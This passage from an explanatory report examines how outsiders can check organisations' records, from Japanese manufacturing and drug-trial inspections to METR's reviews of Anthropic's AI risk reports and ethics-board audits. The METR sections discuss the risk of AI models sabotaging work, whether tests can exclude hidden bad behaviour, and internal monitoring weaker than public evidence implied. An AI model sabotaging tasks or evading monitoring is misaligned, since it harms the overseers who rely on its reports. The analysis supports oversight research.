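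Nissan's investigators blamed a shortage of inspectors, training rules that staff considered unreasonable, and the distance between managers and the factory floor. Senior quality managers didn't know about the practice. Employees knew of the whistleblowing system but thought using it wouldn't change anything.

Japan's later scandals came to light through both company checks and government investigations. Nissan (2018) found through voluntary internal checks that staff had rewritten measurements in emissions tests. Toyota reported problems with its own vehicle certification in June 2024, and the ministry's on-site investigations then identified eight more cases.

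### Why records and work drift apart

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, offered one explanation in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can't watch most of the work they have to judge, so they examine an organisation's system of control instead, including its procedures, forms and internal checks. The organisation then reshapes itself to give auditors something to examine. Power thought this could fail in two ways. Staff may keep the paperwork separate from the real work, as Nissan's foremen did. Or the paperwork may start to shape the work, so that professionals neglect whatever an auditor can't count.

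Power based the argument mainly on an interpretation of British institutions, not on measurements. It is hard to test because a critic can treat both good and bad records as signs that an organisation has adapted to its auditors. Adapting can also be useful, since a hospital that must record its sponge counts may count more carefully.

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but gave employers little guidance on how to comply. In *Working Law* (2016), Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, describes how employers responded with written policies, training and complaint procedures, which lawyers and personnel managers promoted as the way to comply. Judges gradually came to accept these measures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

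Edelman and colleagues tested this idea in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred to structures such as complaint procedures more often as time passed. They were most likely to defer when the worker had little power, or when the case depended on something inside the organisation that a judge couldn't observe. Published opinions cover only a small share of disputes, and sometimes a complaint procedure is good evidence. But judges also find it hard to observe the quality of an ethics review, so they may be tempted to accept the existence of a committee as evidence of that quality.

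### Inspectors who can see the originals

Drug regulators have had some success with record-keeping, even though Power's and Edelman's arguments can make it sound hopeless. They can inspect the original medical charts and refuse to rely on data they don't trust. The US Food and Drug Administration alone completed 2,836 routine inspections of this kind between 2017 and 2023, according to *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes* (McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney, 2025).

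The best evidence of improvement comes from Japan. *A descriptive research* reports how often on-site inspections led to the removal of patients' data from drug applications that were later approved. This happened in 22 of 217 inspected applications (10%) from 2007 to 2009, but in 4 of 282 (1%) from 2015 to 2017. Inspection probably contributed to the fall, but the study had no comparison group, and better software or more lenient inspectors could explain some of it.

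In China, a credible threat of penalties quickly led companies to withdraw drug applications. On 22 July 2015, the country's drug regulator told companies with 1,622 pending applications to check their own trial data. They could withdraw without penalty, but if inspectors later found false data in a company's application, the regulator would refuse all of that company's applications for three years. Chen, Chen and Chen (2021) report in *The appearance and increase in the quantity and proportion* that more than 80% of the applications were withdrawn. Large-scale inspections didn't begin until November. Not every withdrawn application necessarily contained fabricated data, since some companies may have doubted their records or wanted to avoid the risk.

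Chen and colleagues believe that trial quality then improved, though they mainly measured cost. Companies began paying for coordinators to help doctors with trial paperwork, and this expense soon made up about a third of the cost of the lung cancer trials in the study. Some coordinators also took over medical evaluations that the doctors should have done, so the paperwork could look better even when a less qualified person had made the judgement behind it.

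Surprise visits have a more mixed record. Nissan's foremen could hide trainees only because they knew when auditors were coming, and the company later promised unannounced internal audits. But *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers et al., 2017) reports a randomized trial in Danish hospitals in which surprise visits didn't reveal more problems than announced ones. Surprise should matter most for things staff can change in an hour, such as who is wearing the badge.

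Inspectors don't have to check everything. *Evaluation of Data Errors and Monitoring Activities in a Trial in Japan* compared hospitals where monitors checked all the data with hospitals that switched to partial checks. Monitoring visits took 12.0 hours per patient with full checks and 9.7 with partial checks, but the number of corrections per patient was similar (24.3 and 21.8).

### What people don't write down

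Inspections and penalties can also make people more careful about what they put in writing. In a US lawsuit, each side can usually demand the other's relevant documents. If an engineer writes "this could kill someone" and the company sells the product anyway, that sentence may become the main evidence against it. The company's lawyers may advise staff to write only facts, or to phone instead. This can prevent careless exaggeration, but it also keeps the record free of the early doubts that an outsider would most like to see.

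Legal privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. It doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a company can't hide a failed test by sending the result to a lawyer. But the company may be able to withhold the memo in which staff explained to the lawyer why the test failed and what might happen next, so an outsider can have all the test results without the staff's reasoning about them.

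In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. He criticised the company for training employees to avoid certain words, adding lawyers to emails that didn't need legal advice, and letting internal chats delete themselves after 24 hours, but he didn't penalise it for these practices.

Companies also have reasons to keep good records. A developer with no evidence of a careful review will find it harder to defend itself in court, and judges can punish the destruction of evidence. US courts generally don't allow later safety improvements as proof of earlier negligence, so a company can fix a product without admitting fault. Nobody has a good estimate of the net effect of these pressures, because concerns that people decided not to write down are very hard to count.

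Aviation deals with part of this problem by protecting people who report mistakes. In 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain ridge near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same ridge, but no system existed to warn other airlines. The US regulator set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the scheme the following year.

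Pilots, air traffic controllers and others now send their reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the reports. The regulator may not use the reports to penalise anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension even if the regulator learns of the violation some other way.

This arrangement encourages candour, but an outsider can't use the reports to check a particular flight, because the identifying details have been removed. The reports also don't show how common a problem is, because filing them is voluntary. Airlines still need flight recorders, maintenance records and inspections, and crash investigators can examine all of them.

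### Which findings apply to AI?

The percentages from Copenhagen shouldn't carry over to AI companies, but accuracy probably differs between types of record in a similar way. An AI developer's version numbers and test dates are likely to be more accurate than a statement that "the board considered the alternatives". Test scores that depend on someone's judgement also need more scrutiny than dates. An outsider could ask independent graders, like the radiologists who reread the scans, to score a sample of a model's answers without seeing the original marks.

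An AI developer whose earlier models caused no disaster may treat the next risk assessment as a formality, as happened with the Nimrod. Past experience is an even weaker guide in AI, because a new model can have abilities that its predecessors lacked, whereas the Nimrod had been the same basic aircraft for decades.

The reassuring result from clinical trials is less likely to apply to AI projects. Small errors scattered among hundreds of patients tend to cancel out, but a decision to release an AI system may depend on whether a single test crossed a threshold. One wrong setting can also affect every result in the file, as it did when a misconfiguration left Anthropic's cybersecurity tests connected to the internet.

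Checking should take less work in AI, where most of the original data is already digital and auditors don't have to visit 63 hospitals to find it. But an AI developer often controls both the original logs and the summary, much like the centre that invented 438 patients. In drug trials, doctors keep the medical charts mainly to treat patients, and the drug company doesn't control them.

AI regulators may also struggle to repeat China's success with drug companies, which can't sell a new drug without approval. California's SB 53 requires no such approval. A company with doubtful records could reasonably decide to risk the law's modest fines, but a three-year ban on new products would be much harder to ignore.

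A protected reporting scheme could work for AI if the body receiving the reports had no power to punish, but anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation. Thousands of pilots might have made the same mistake on the same approach, but only a few companies train the most powerful models, so a report about an unusual failure could identify the company and perhaps the team.

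## What have outside reviewers learned from AI companies' risk reports?

Drug inspectors can demand a hospital's original charts, but the closest equivalent in AI has so far been voluntary. Since 2025, Anthropic has let the nonprofit METR review several of its risk reports, with much more access on some occasions than on others. Anthropic's staff were assembling records for METR when they found the missing transcripts. METR agreed every time that the risk was low, but not always that Anthropic's documents had shown this.

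### October 2025: a checklist and one interview

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the company's first report of this kind, written as practice for duties it might later have under its own safety framework. It assessed the risk of sabotage by two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes without being asked and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with a critique by its own staff and an outside critique by METR.

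METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review process in unusual detail. Anthropic shared the first draft on 20 August, with its planned redactions marked. METR also received the internal critique, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. The last draft arrived on 26 October, and METR published its review two days later.

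Early on, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its judgement would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one with a short explanation. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce the abilities under test, and another was that Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's most dangerous abilities. This is a clever way to deal with omissions, because a company can leave an awkward fact out of a report without saying anything false, but it would be making a false statement if it confirmed that there was no such fact. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew better could object.

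In one reply, Anthropic said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, which matters because reviewers read that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR needed no access to the company's systems for this, but the method worked only because Anthropic was willing to look for evidence against its own answer and report it.

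METR also wanted to ask employees who hadn't seen the checklist answers what they believed to be true. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers, and by the time of publication METR had interviewed one person, whose account broadly matched the company's. One interview can't reveal much, and the interviewee was a volunteer rather than a randomly chosen employee. If one in five of the relevant employees knew that an answer was wrong, a single interview with a randomly chosen employee would have a 20% chance of reaching one of them, while 15 such interviews would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁵).

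Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much more "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. METR says it couldn't directly verify these figures, so it had to trust Anthropic. The figures were also among the few redactions that mattered to METR's assessment, so the public had to trust METR about them.

For the other redactions, METR compared the full and public texts, reported that Anthropic had marked each removal in place, and judged the removals justified on balance. Without that comparison, readers couldn't rule out unmarked cuts elsewhere in the report.

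METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic had overstated how far its tests could rule out hidden bad behaviour. An earlier version of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, while the final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, a few of them new. Anthropic had dealt with many of the earlier issues by changing its report. These changes improved the report, but someone who read only the final review would underestimate how many problems the report's first draft had.

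A non-disclosure agreement let Anthropic inspect METR's review before publication. METR understood informally that the inspection was meant to protect secrets, not to approve conclusions, and Anthropic changed nothing. When METR announced the review, it also warned that its practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game them. Most of the private evidence came from Anthropic, so a dishonest developer in its position could have chosen what to send.

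### Spring 2026: a conclusion without enough evidence

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again received the unredacted text and other internal materials. It also had its own measurement of how long a task the model could complete, and its own preliminary results from several unreleased tests.

Anthropic's report had two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR published a review of each and recommended the first review to readers, because it assessed the original version that Anthropic had sent. This largely solves the problem from October, because an outsider can compare the two reviews and see what the company corrected only after somebody pointed it out.

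METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's main alignment assessment had missed, and suspected that there might be more. METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been on sale for weeks without a major incident.

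In May, METR was considerably more critical of a different argument. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research and development (R&D), relying partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research showing that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it.

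METR also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one person's missing answer as a "no". An error like this matters more in a small survey. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people are asked whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and nine say no while one leaves the question blank. "All ten said no" would be false, and the tenth person might have said yes. Even if ten randomly chosen people all said no, about a quarter of the staff could still disagree. If 26% did, a sample of ten would miss all of them about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 5%).

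METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research. The model was therefore probably as safe as Anthropic claimed, although the reasoning in the report didn't establish this.

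Some of the outside evidence also appeared only after the model's release, so it could reassure METR in May but couldn't have justified a decision in February. To judge whether a company reviewed a release properly, an outsider needs to know which evidence existed on the day of the decision. Even after release, weeks of ordinary use are much better at revealing common failures than rare ones.

The same report shows that a document can withhold a lot of information without redacting any text. METR received no specific redactions to comment on, but the report relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey, none of which readers could examine in full. METR had seen some of this material through other work with Anthropic. It didn't review whether withholding the material from the public was appropriate, although it had reviewed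 the redactions in October.

### Four companies at once

In late 2025, METR announced a plan to assess whole companies periodically, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot covered AI agents that the companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March.

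The report opens by stating that, except where the text notes otherwise, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. Readers can't check this, but they know to look for gaps where the text notes a redaction. A company's employees could also show that the statement was false if they later found that METR had left out something decisive.

An assessment that depends on companies' consent can still mislead readers because of its terms. If a company must approve every piece of non-public evidence before publication, evaluators have a reason to build their argument on material they expect the company to approve. If companies can also withdraw without any announcement, the published results may look better than the full set. For example, if six companies joined and the two with the worst results left, readers would see four fairly reassuring results and might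 take them as typical of the industry.

Needing a company's consent may also affect an evaluator's judgement without leaving a trace. An evaluator who hopes to return next year has a reason to choose the milder of two defensible words, and may not notice doing it. Readers could allow for some of this effect if evaluators always published which companies had joined or left and what kinds of evidence the companies had refused to release.

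### Reading the report, or working inside the company

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend), automated R&D, and chemical and biological weapons. METR reviewed the first two parts under very different conditions.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed one section of Anthropic's report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. They say they relied solely on the internal version of the report, and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback and kept all its conclusions.

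Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk had indeed probably been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also read examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. However, a review of one document couldn't establish how typical those examples were.

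METR's other team spent far longer on the question of automated research. It produced a review of that section and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly 28 weeks of work for one person. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

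*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team examined performance data for released and unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

With this access, METR could calculate its own estimate as well as criticise Anthropic's argument. It used an index that combines scores on many tests, and found that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices of method gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR could also test whether faster growth in training compute explained the acceleration, which nobody could have done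 from the risk report alone. Lorica writes that the researchers were confident that it didn't.

The longer investigation also led METR to question a conclusion in the risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, with much less information, METR could say that the argument about automated research was inadequate, and by November it could also say in which direction the conclusion might be wrong.

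Lorica notes that even this team didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

Jurkovic and colleagues started under older terms of access, which were changing while they worked. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), from 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic explained that it couldn't publish all safety-relevant material because some would help malicious people or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. A Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, adds that six METR staff received company hardware, desks and almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic has no veto over the publication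 of their risk analysis. Whether people who work this way stay independent is a separate question.

| Published | What METR had | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Full draft, internal critique, written answers, one checking interview; almost ten weeks | Risk low; some arguments overstated |
| March 2026, sabotage | Full text, other internal materials, own tests | Risk very low; several claims weak; confidence partly from weeks of public use |
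| May 2026, automated research | Report, some non-public material, own tests | Risk very low, but the report's evidence didn't show it |
| 20 October 2026, misalignment | Internal report only | Risk probably low, mainly because abilities were limited; report far from adequate |
| 5 November 2026, automated research | Internal report and data, about 15 interviews; over eleven weeks | Risk low, but warning threshold plausibly crossed; progress about twice as fast |

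The reviews in the table differ in more than access. Their subjects changed, the models became more capable, and METR presumably got better at the work, so the table can't show how much any one of these differences mattered. All five reviews also come from one organisation and concern one company. Other reviewers might have been stricter or more lenient, and a company that invites repeated criticism and publishes it is unlikely to be typical.

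A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows how high the risks actually were. No catastrophe followed, but there would usually have been none even if the risk had been several times higher than Anthropic estimated. METR's five verdicts of "low" are therefore hard to weigh. If METR would often reach the same verdict when the risk was high but the evidence was hard to find, its agreement would be little better evidence than the easily signed form in the earlier example. To find out how often that happens, somebody would have to give METR reports on models with planted faults and count how many it caught.

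METR's criticisms are easier to trust than its agreement, because readers can see that a miscounted answer or a missing step is a problem without knowing the true level of risk. METR also rejected the evidence in May, which suggests that it doesn't approve everything by habit.

Better reviewers alone wouldn't fix this. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" more than the science can yet support. Companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an advanced system would try to undermine human control. So METR has mostly been judging arguments. It could check parts of them, such as a survey count or a growth rate, but whether those parts justified a conclusion of "low risk" remained a matter of opinion.

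### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report, which differed on an important estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it seemed plausible that the factor exceeded two overall.

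The public sentence may well have been accurate. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, which is less than two. METR later tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI, which also suggests a figure below two. If progress had doubled, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 1). That calculation is rough because METR measured how fast models improved on tests, which may differ from what Anthropic was estimating in August.

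The public version left out the uncertainty. Someone who sees a one-in-three chance that a figure exceeds two can honestly say that it is probably below two, but "not yet" suggests that someone has checked. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The numerical difference is small, but it matters because METR also thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, and a reader who sees "not yet" has little reason to ask how close they are.

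Checking the file's authenticity would not have revealed this, because both versions were genuine and dated from the same month, and neither contained an obviously false figure. To catch it, one person has to read both versions and judge whether the public one would leave a reader with the same beliefs. METR had done part of this in 2025 when it compared the redacted and unredacted reports, but an edited sentence is harder to spot than a blacked-out one.

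### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR said at the top of its report that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential material that might help its competitors move faster.

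METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least have a list of the gaps. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

The loss is greater because the missing evidence didn't point clearly in one direction. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. According to Brinsa, "most" of the METR staff on the project judged that progress had roughly doubled, which suggests that some didn't. Another expert with the same evidence might have sided with the minority, but outsiders have no way to find out.

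METR could therefore check much more than its readers can. It could recalculate the growth in test scores from Anthropic's internal data, compare it with the records of computing power, and ask staff to explain anything odd. Readers can repeat part of the recalculation, using published scores for released models, but they have to take METR's word for the comparison and the staff's explanations. The 80% figure was a guess even for METR, which had full access.

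Readers can still check how wide the ranges are, whether the conclusion stays within them, and whether METR reports results that weaken its own headline. METR did report one such result, a figure of 1.4 with other companies' models, which is well below two. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. An outsider could investigate both with public data.

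Most people will see less detail than METR gave. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. This fairly summarizes METR's central estimate, but METR also said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

### Parliament asks for the full version

According to Faisal (2026) in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, on 27 November. He asked for the complete METR assessment by 4 December or an explanation of each redaction.

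Anthropic refused to give the committee the omitted information on the day of the deadline. In a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but considered the information too sensitive to share. White gave one general reason for the redactions, that the information could accelerate other AI developers, and didn't explain them individually. White accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

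Byrne (2026) answered the same day, in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that the company could still show it privately to a committee responsible for scrutiny. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

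The company's reason has some merit. If METR is right that progress has roughly doubled, a document explaining how would be valuable to every competitor, and Anthropic's chief executive has publicly called for the industry to slow down. But this is a reason to keep the evidence from rival developers, not from a parliamentary committee. A leak would still be possible, but the two sides could reduce that risk by having a few members or advisers read the file on Anthropic's premises, much as Illinois will allow for its auditors.

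Those readers could find out whether the missing evidence supports an estimate of 2 better than an estimate of 1.3, and whether each redaction protects a trade secret. But they would still see only what METR selected from Anthropic's data, so they couldn't tell what METR had never seen.

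## Can an ethics review be judged from its paper trail?

When METR read Anthropic's risk reports, it could recount survey responses and recalculate a growth rate. An ethics review gives an outsider far fewer numbers to check. Suppose the sepsis tool's board had also discussed whether the hospital should tell patients that software ranks them, and decided that a notice in the waiting room was enough. No test could show that the board was wrong, though another board, just as honest and competent, might have wanted a nurse to tell every patient in person.

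The standard is often vague as well. The evaluation plan set a limit of 1% for missed sepsis, but ethics reviewers usually start from a broad principle such as fairness and have to decide what it means before they can apply it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of older emergency patients have sepsis and 5% of younger ones do. A perfect tool would mark exactly those patients as urgent. That is fair if fairness means making no more mistakes about one group than the other, but not if it means marking the same share of each group as urgent. The tool could meet that second standard only by missing some patients with sepsis or raising false alarms about patients without it. The quality of the review depends largely on how carefully the reviewers choose between such definitions.

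An outsider can still check who took part in the review, when they met, what information they had and what changed as a result, but judging whether they reached the right answer is a separate task. The English judges whose approach Cobbe and colleagues borrowed mostly review procedure, but they will also overturn a decision so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. An outsider could apply a similar test by giving the same file to several independent panels without telling them what the board decided. If five panels all refuse a project that the developer's board approved, the developer would need to give strong reasons for the approval. If they split three to two, either answer is probably defensible. Panels of similar people may all miss the same problem, though, so even five matching answers wouldn't prove that the answer is right.

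### Checkable statements at AstraZeneca

AstraZeneca, a drug company with more than 76,000 employees, published five ethics principles for data and AI in November 2020. A year later, it hired an outside firm to assess how far its staff had adopted them. Mökander and Floridi (2022) describe the audit in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*. Over 12 months, they sat in on meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, and a non-disclosure agreement prevents the researchers from naming the audit firm.

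Before the audit, the company broke each principle into shorter statements in an internal compliance document. The table paraphrases one statement for each principle and gives an example of a finding that could contradict it.

| Principle | AstraZeneca's statement | Finding that could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Private and secure | We act in line with the intended use of data | A project that used patients' data for an unrelated purpose |
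| Explainable and transparent | We are open about our systems' limitations | A weakness in the test results that users never heard about |
| Fair | We endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets | Hard to name, since a poor dataset can follow a sincere effort |
| Accountable | We match governance to a system's impact and risk | A high-risk project that skipped the company's AI review board |
| Human-centric and socially beneficial | People oversee our systems | A system in use with nobody assigned to oversee it |

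The fairness statement is the weakest because nobody can prove that a company failed to endeavour. A checkable version might read, "Every dataset we have used since January to train a diagnostic model includes at least 200 patients over 80." An auditor could check that in an afternoon, but a company could meet it and still treat older patients badly. Mökander and Floridi cite a list of more than 20 measures of fairness, and picking one is itself an ethical decision that somebody should have to defend.

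The auditors reviewed the company's overall governance and looked at selected projects in depth. They interviewed key decision-makers and read sample documents, but they didn't examine code, datasets or the models' outputs. They asked open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system was fair, instead of using a yes-or-no checklist. One auditor told the researchers that the richest information came from listening to the answers and asking follow-up questions. Someone who only reviews documents can't do that. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, roughly a year's work for one person, and Mökander and Floridi still call it relatively light-touch.

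One employee complained that the auditors were asking only about basic assumptions and complete documentation, and added, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" The same person couldn't answer a question about one system's training data because an outside partner held the data and had not given access to it. Another employee worried that the team was focusing on the audit instead of on doing the right thing.

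A manager objected that the team had no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with long-established statistical methods. Such disagreements about what counts as AI affect what an audit can prove. AstraZeneca had listed examples of what its rules covered but had no full inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to identify projects to examine. Mökander and Floridi don't suggest that anyone hid a project, but good results from projects that the business picked are weak evidence about the rest. Some parts of the company hadn't heard of the compliance document when the audit took place.

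Mökander and Floridi conclude that an audit of this kind can verify claims about a company's management systems but is "fundamentally unable" to verify what effects a self-learning system will have over time. They didn't measure whether the audit changed how any AI system behaved. An outsider who learned that AstraZeneca had passed an ethics audit could therefore infer something about how the company organises its reviews, but very little about whether a particular system treats patients fairly.

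### What developers leave out of the file

AstraZeneca's auditors arrived after staff had made many of the decisions. Wu (2024), in *Capturing the unobservable in AI development*, argues that interviews and documents produced after decisions are made give "purified accounts", a phrase from studies of scientific laboratories. These accounts explain the final choice but leave out the alternatives, wrong turns and chance remarks that led to it.

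Wu spent October to December 2023 observing the AI team of a Swiss-Maltese foundation that trains diplomats. The team was building a system to transcribe and summarise international conferences. A linguist taught them to divide a conversation into questions and answers, and a debater taught them to divide an answer into key points and supporting facts. The team then programmed the system to summarise speeches this way. A colleague who had covered the same conference for years wanted to know only what was new, so the team began working on that too. The linguist, the debater and the colleague all helped decide which of a diplomat's words would reach the reader, but a technical description of the finished system could easily omit them.

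Wu also noticed that staff discussed ethical problems without calling them ethical. The team's manager worried that a chatbot that answered questions from the transcripts might present a personal opinion as the official position of the United States. For example, if it found a sentence in which Donald Trump called for a border wall, it had no way to determine whether he was president at the time. The manager described this as a performance problem. The team had added a button that showed users the source passages, which helped them catch such mistakes. An outsider who searched the project's files for "ethics" might find nothing about this and wrongly conclude that nobody had considered the harm.

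Wu proposes "ethnographic audit trails", in which a social scientist or ethicist would join the development team and keep a running account of its decisions, including the options it rejected and who influenced the outcome. This account would supplement the automatic logs of when somebody changed the code. Wu gives three examples of what an observer can notice, but he doesn't systematically compare his notes with the team's own documents, so we can't tell from the study how much those documents left out.

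The time required is an obvious obstacle. Wu spent about three months on one project, and at that rate one researcher would need 50 years to cover a company with 200 projects. He accepts that the method uses more resources and scales less well than others, and recommends it where development is new, fast-moving or high-stakes. It is also untested as an audit method. Observers can't follow every change to the code, so they have to guess which ones will matter.

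Observers also influence what they observe. Wu was a paid intern at the foundation, although he did the research independently for his thesis. He drew flowcharts of how panel discussions usually go and wrote a script that told the system to summarise them accordingly, and he lists himself among the people who shaped it. He found that the more programming he could do, the more access he got. An observer who has to be useful to get access will find it harder to criticise the work afterwards. Staff who dislike having a note-taker present can also settle sensitive questions when the observer is absent. An outsider who reads the observer's record is still relying on a document, and its reliability depends on the observer's judgement and independence.

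### Research ethics committees on tape

There is better evidence about ethics reviews in medical research, because researchers have recorded committees at work. In the United States, institutional review boards decide whether studies on people may go ahead. Under federal regulations called the Common Rule, they must consider, among other things, whether the risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits.

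Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012), in *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule*, recorded 20 meetings at ten leading academic medical centres, in which boards reviewed 104 research proposals. The researchers read each application to find which relevant criteria the applicant hadn't dealt with adequately. Then they checked whether the board had discussed those criteria.

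| Criterion | Reviews where the board needed to discuss it | Reviews where nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| Fair selection of participants | 52 | 31 (60%) |
| Risks compared with benefits | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Monitoring data for safety | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Keeping risks as low as possible | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Protecting vulnerable people | 55 | 7 (13%) |
| Informed consent | 104 | 2 (2%) |

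The boards almost always discussed consent, perhaps because a consent form is text that anyone can edit. They skipped the comparison of risks and benefits, arguably the central question, in more than half of the reviews that needed it. In *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, Lidz describes the conversations as thoughtful and serious but sometimes incomplete. Some members may also have read the proposal at home and privately decided that the risks were acceptable. If so, even a perfect recording of the meeting would miss that part of the review.

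Such gaps are hard to spot in minutes. Federal rules require minutes to record attendance, decisions and votes, and to summarise the issues that members disputed. If nobody mentions the risks, there is no dispute to summarise, and the minutes can still meet the rules. An outsider reading an AI company's minutes should therefore list the questions the project raises, then check which ones are missing from the discussion.

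Boards do much better on procedure. Hall, Feske and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards*, used official decision charts to determine the level of review each of 313 approved proposals needed. For the 140 that had gone to a full board, the boards' decisions matched the charts 97.8% of the time. The two studies covered different proposals and were published years apart, but together they suggest that a committee can send nearly every proposal through the right process and still often leave out an important part of the discussion.

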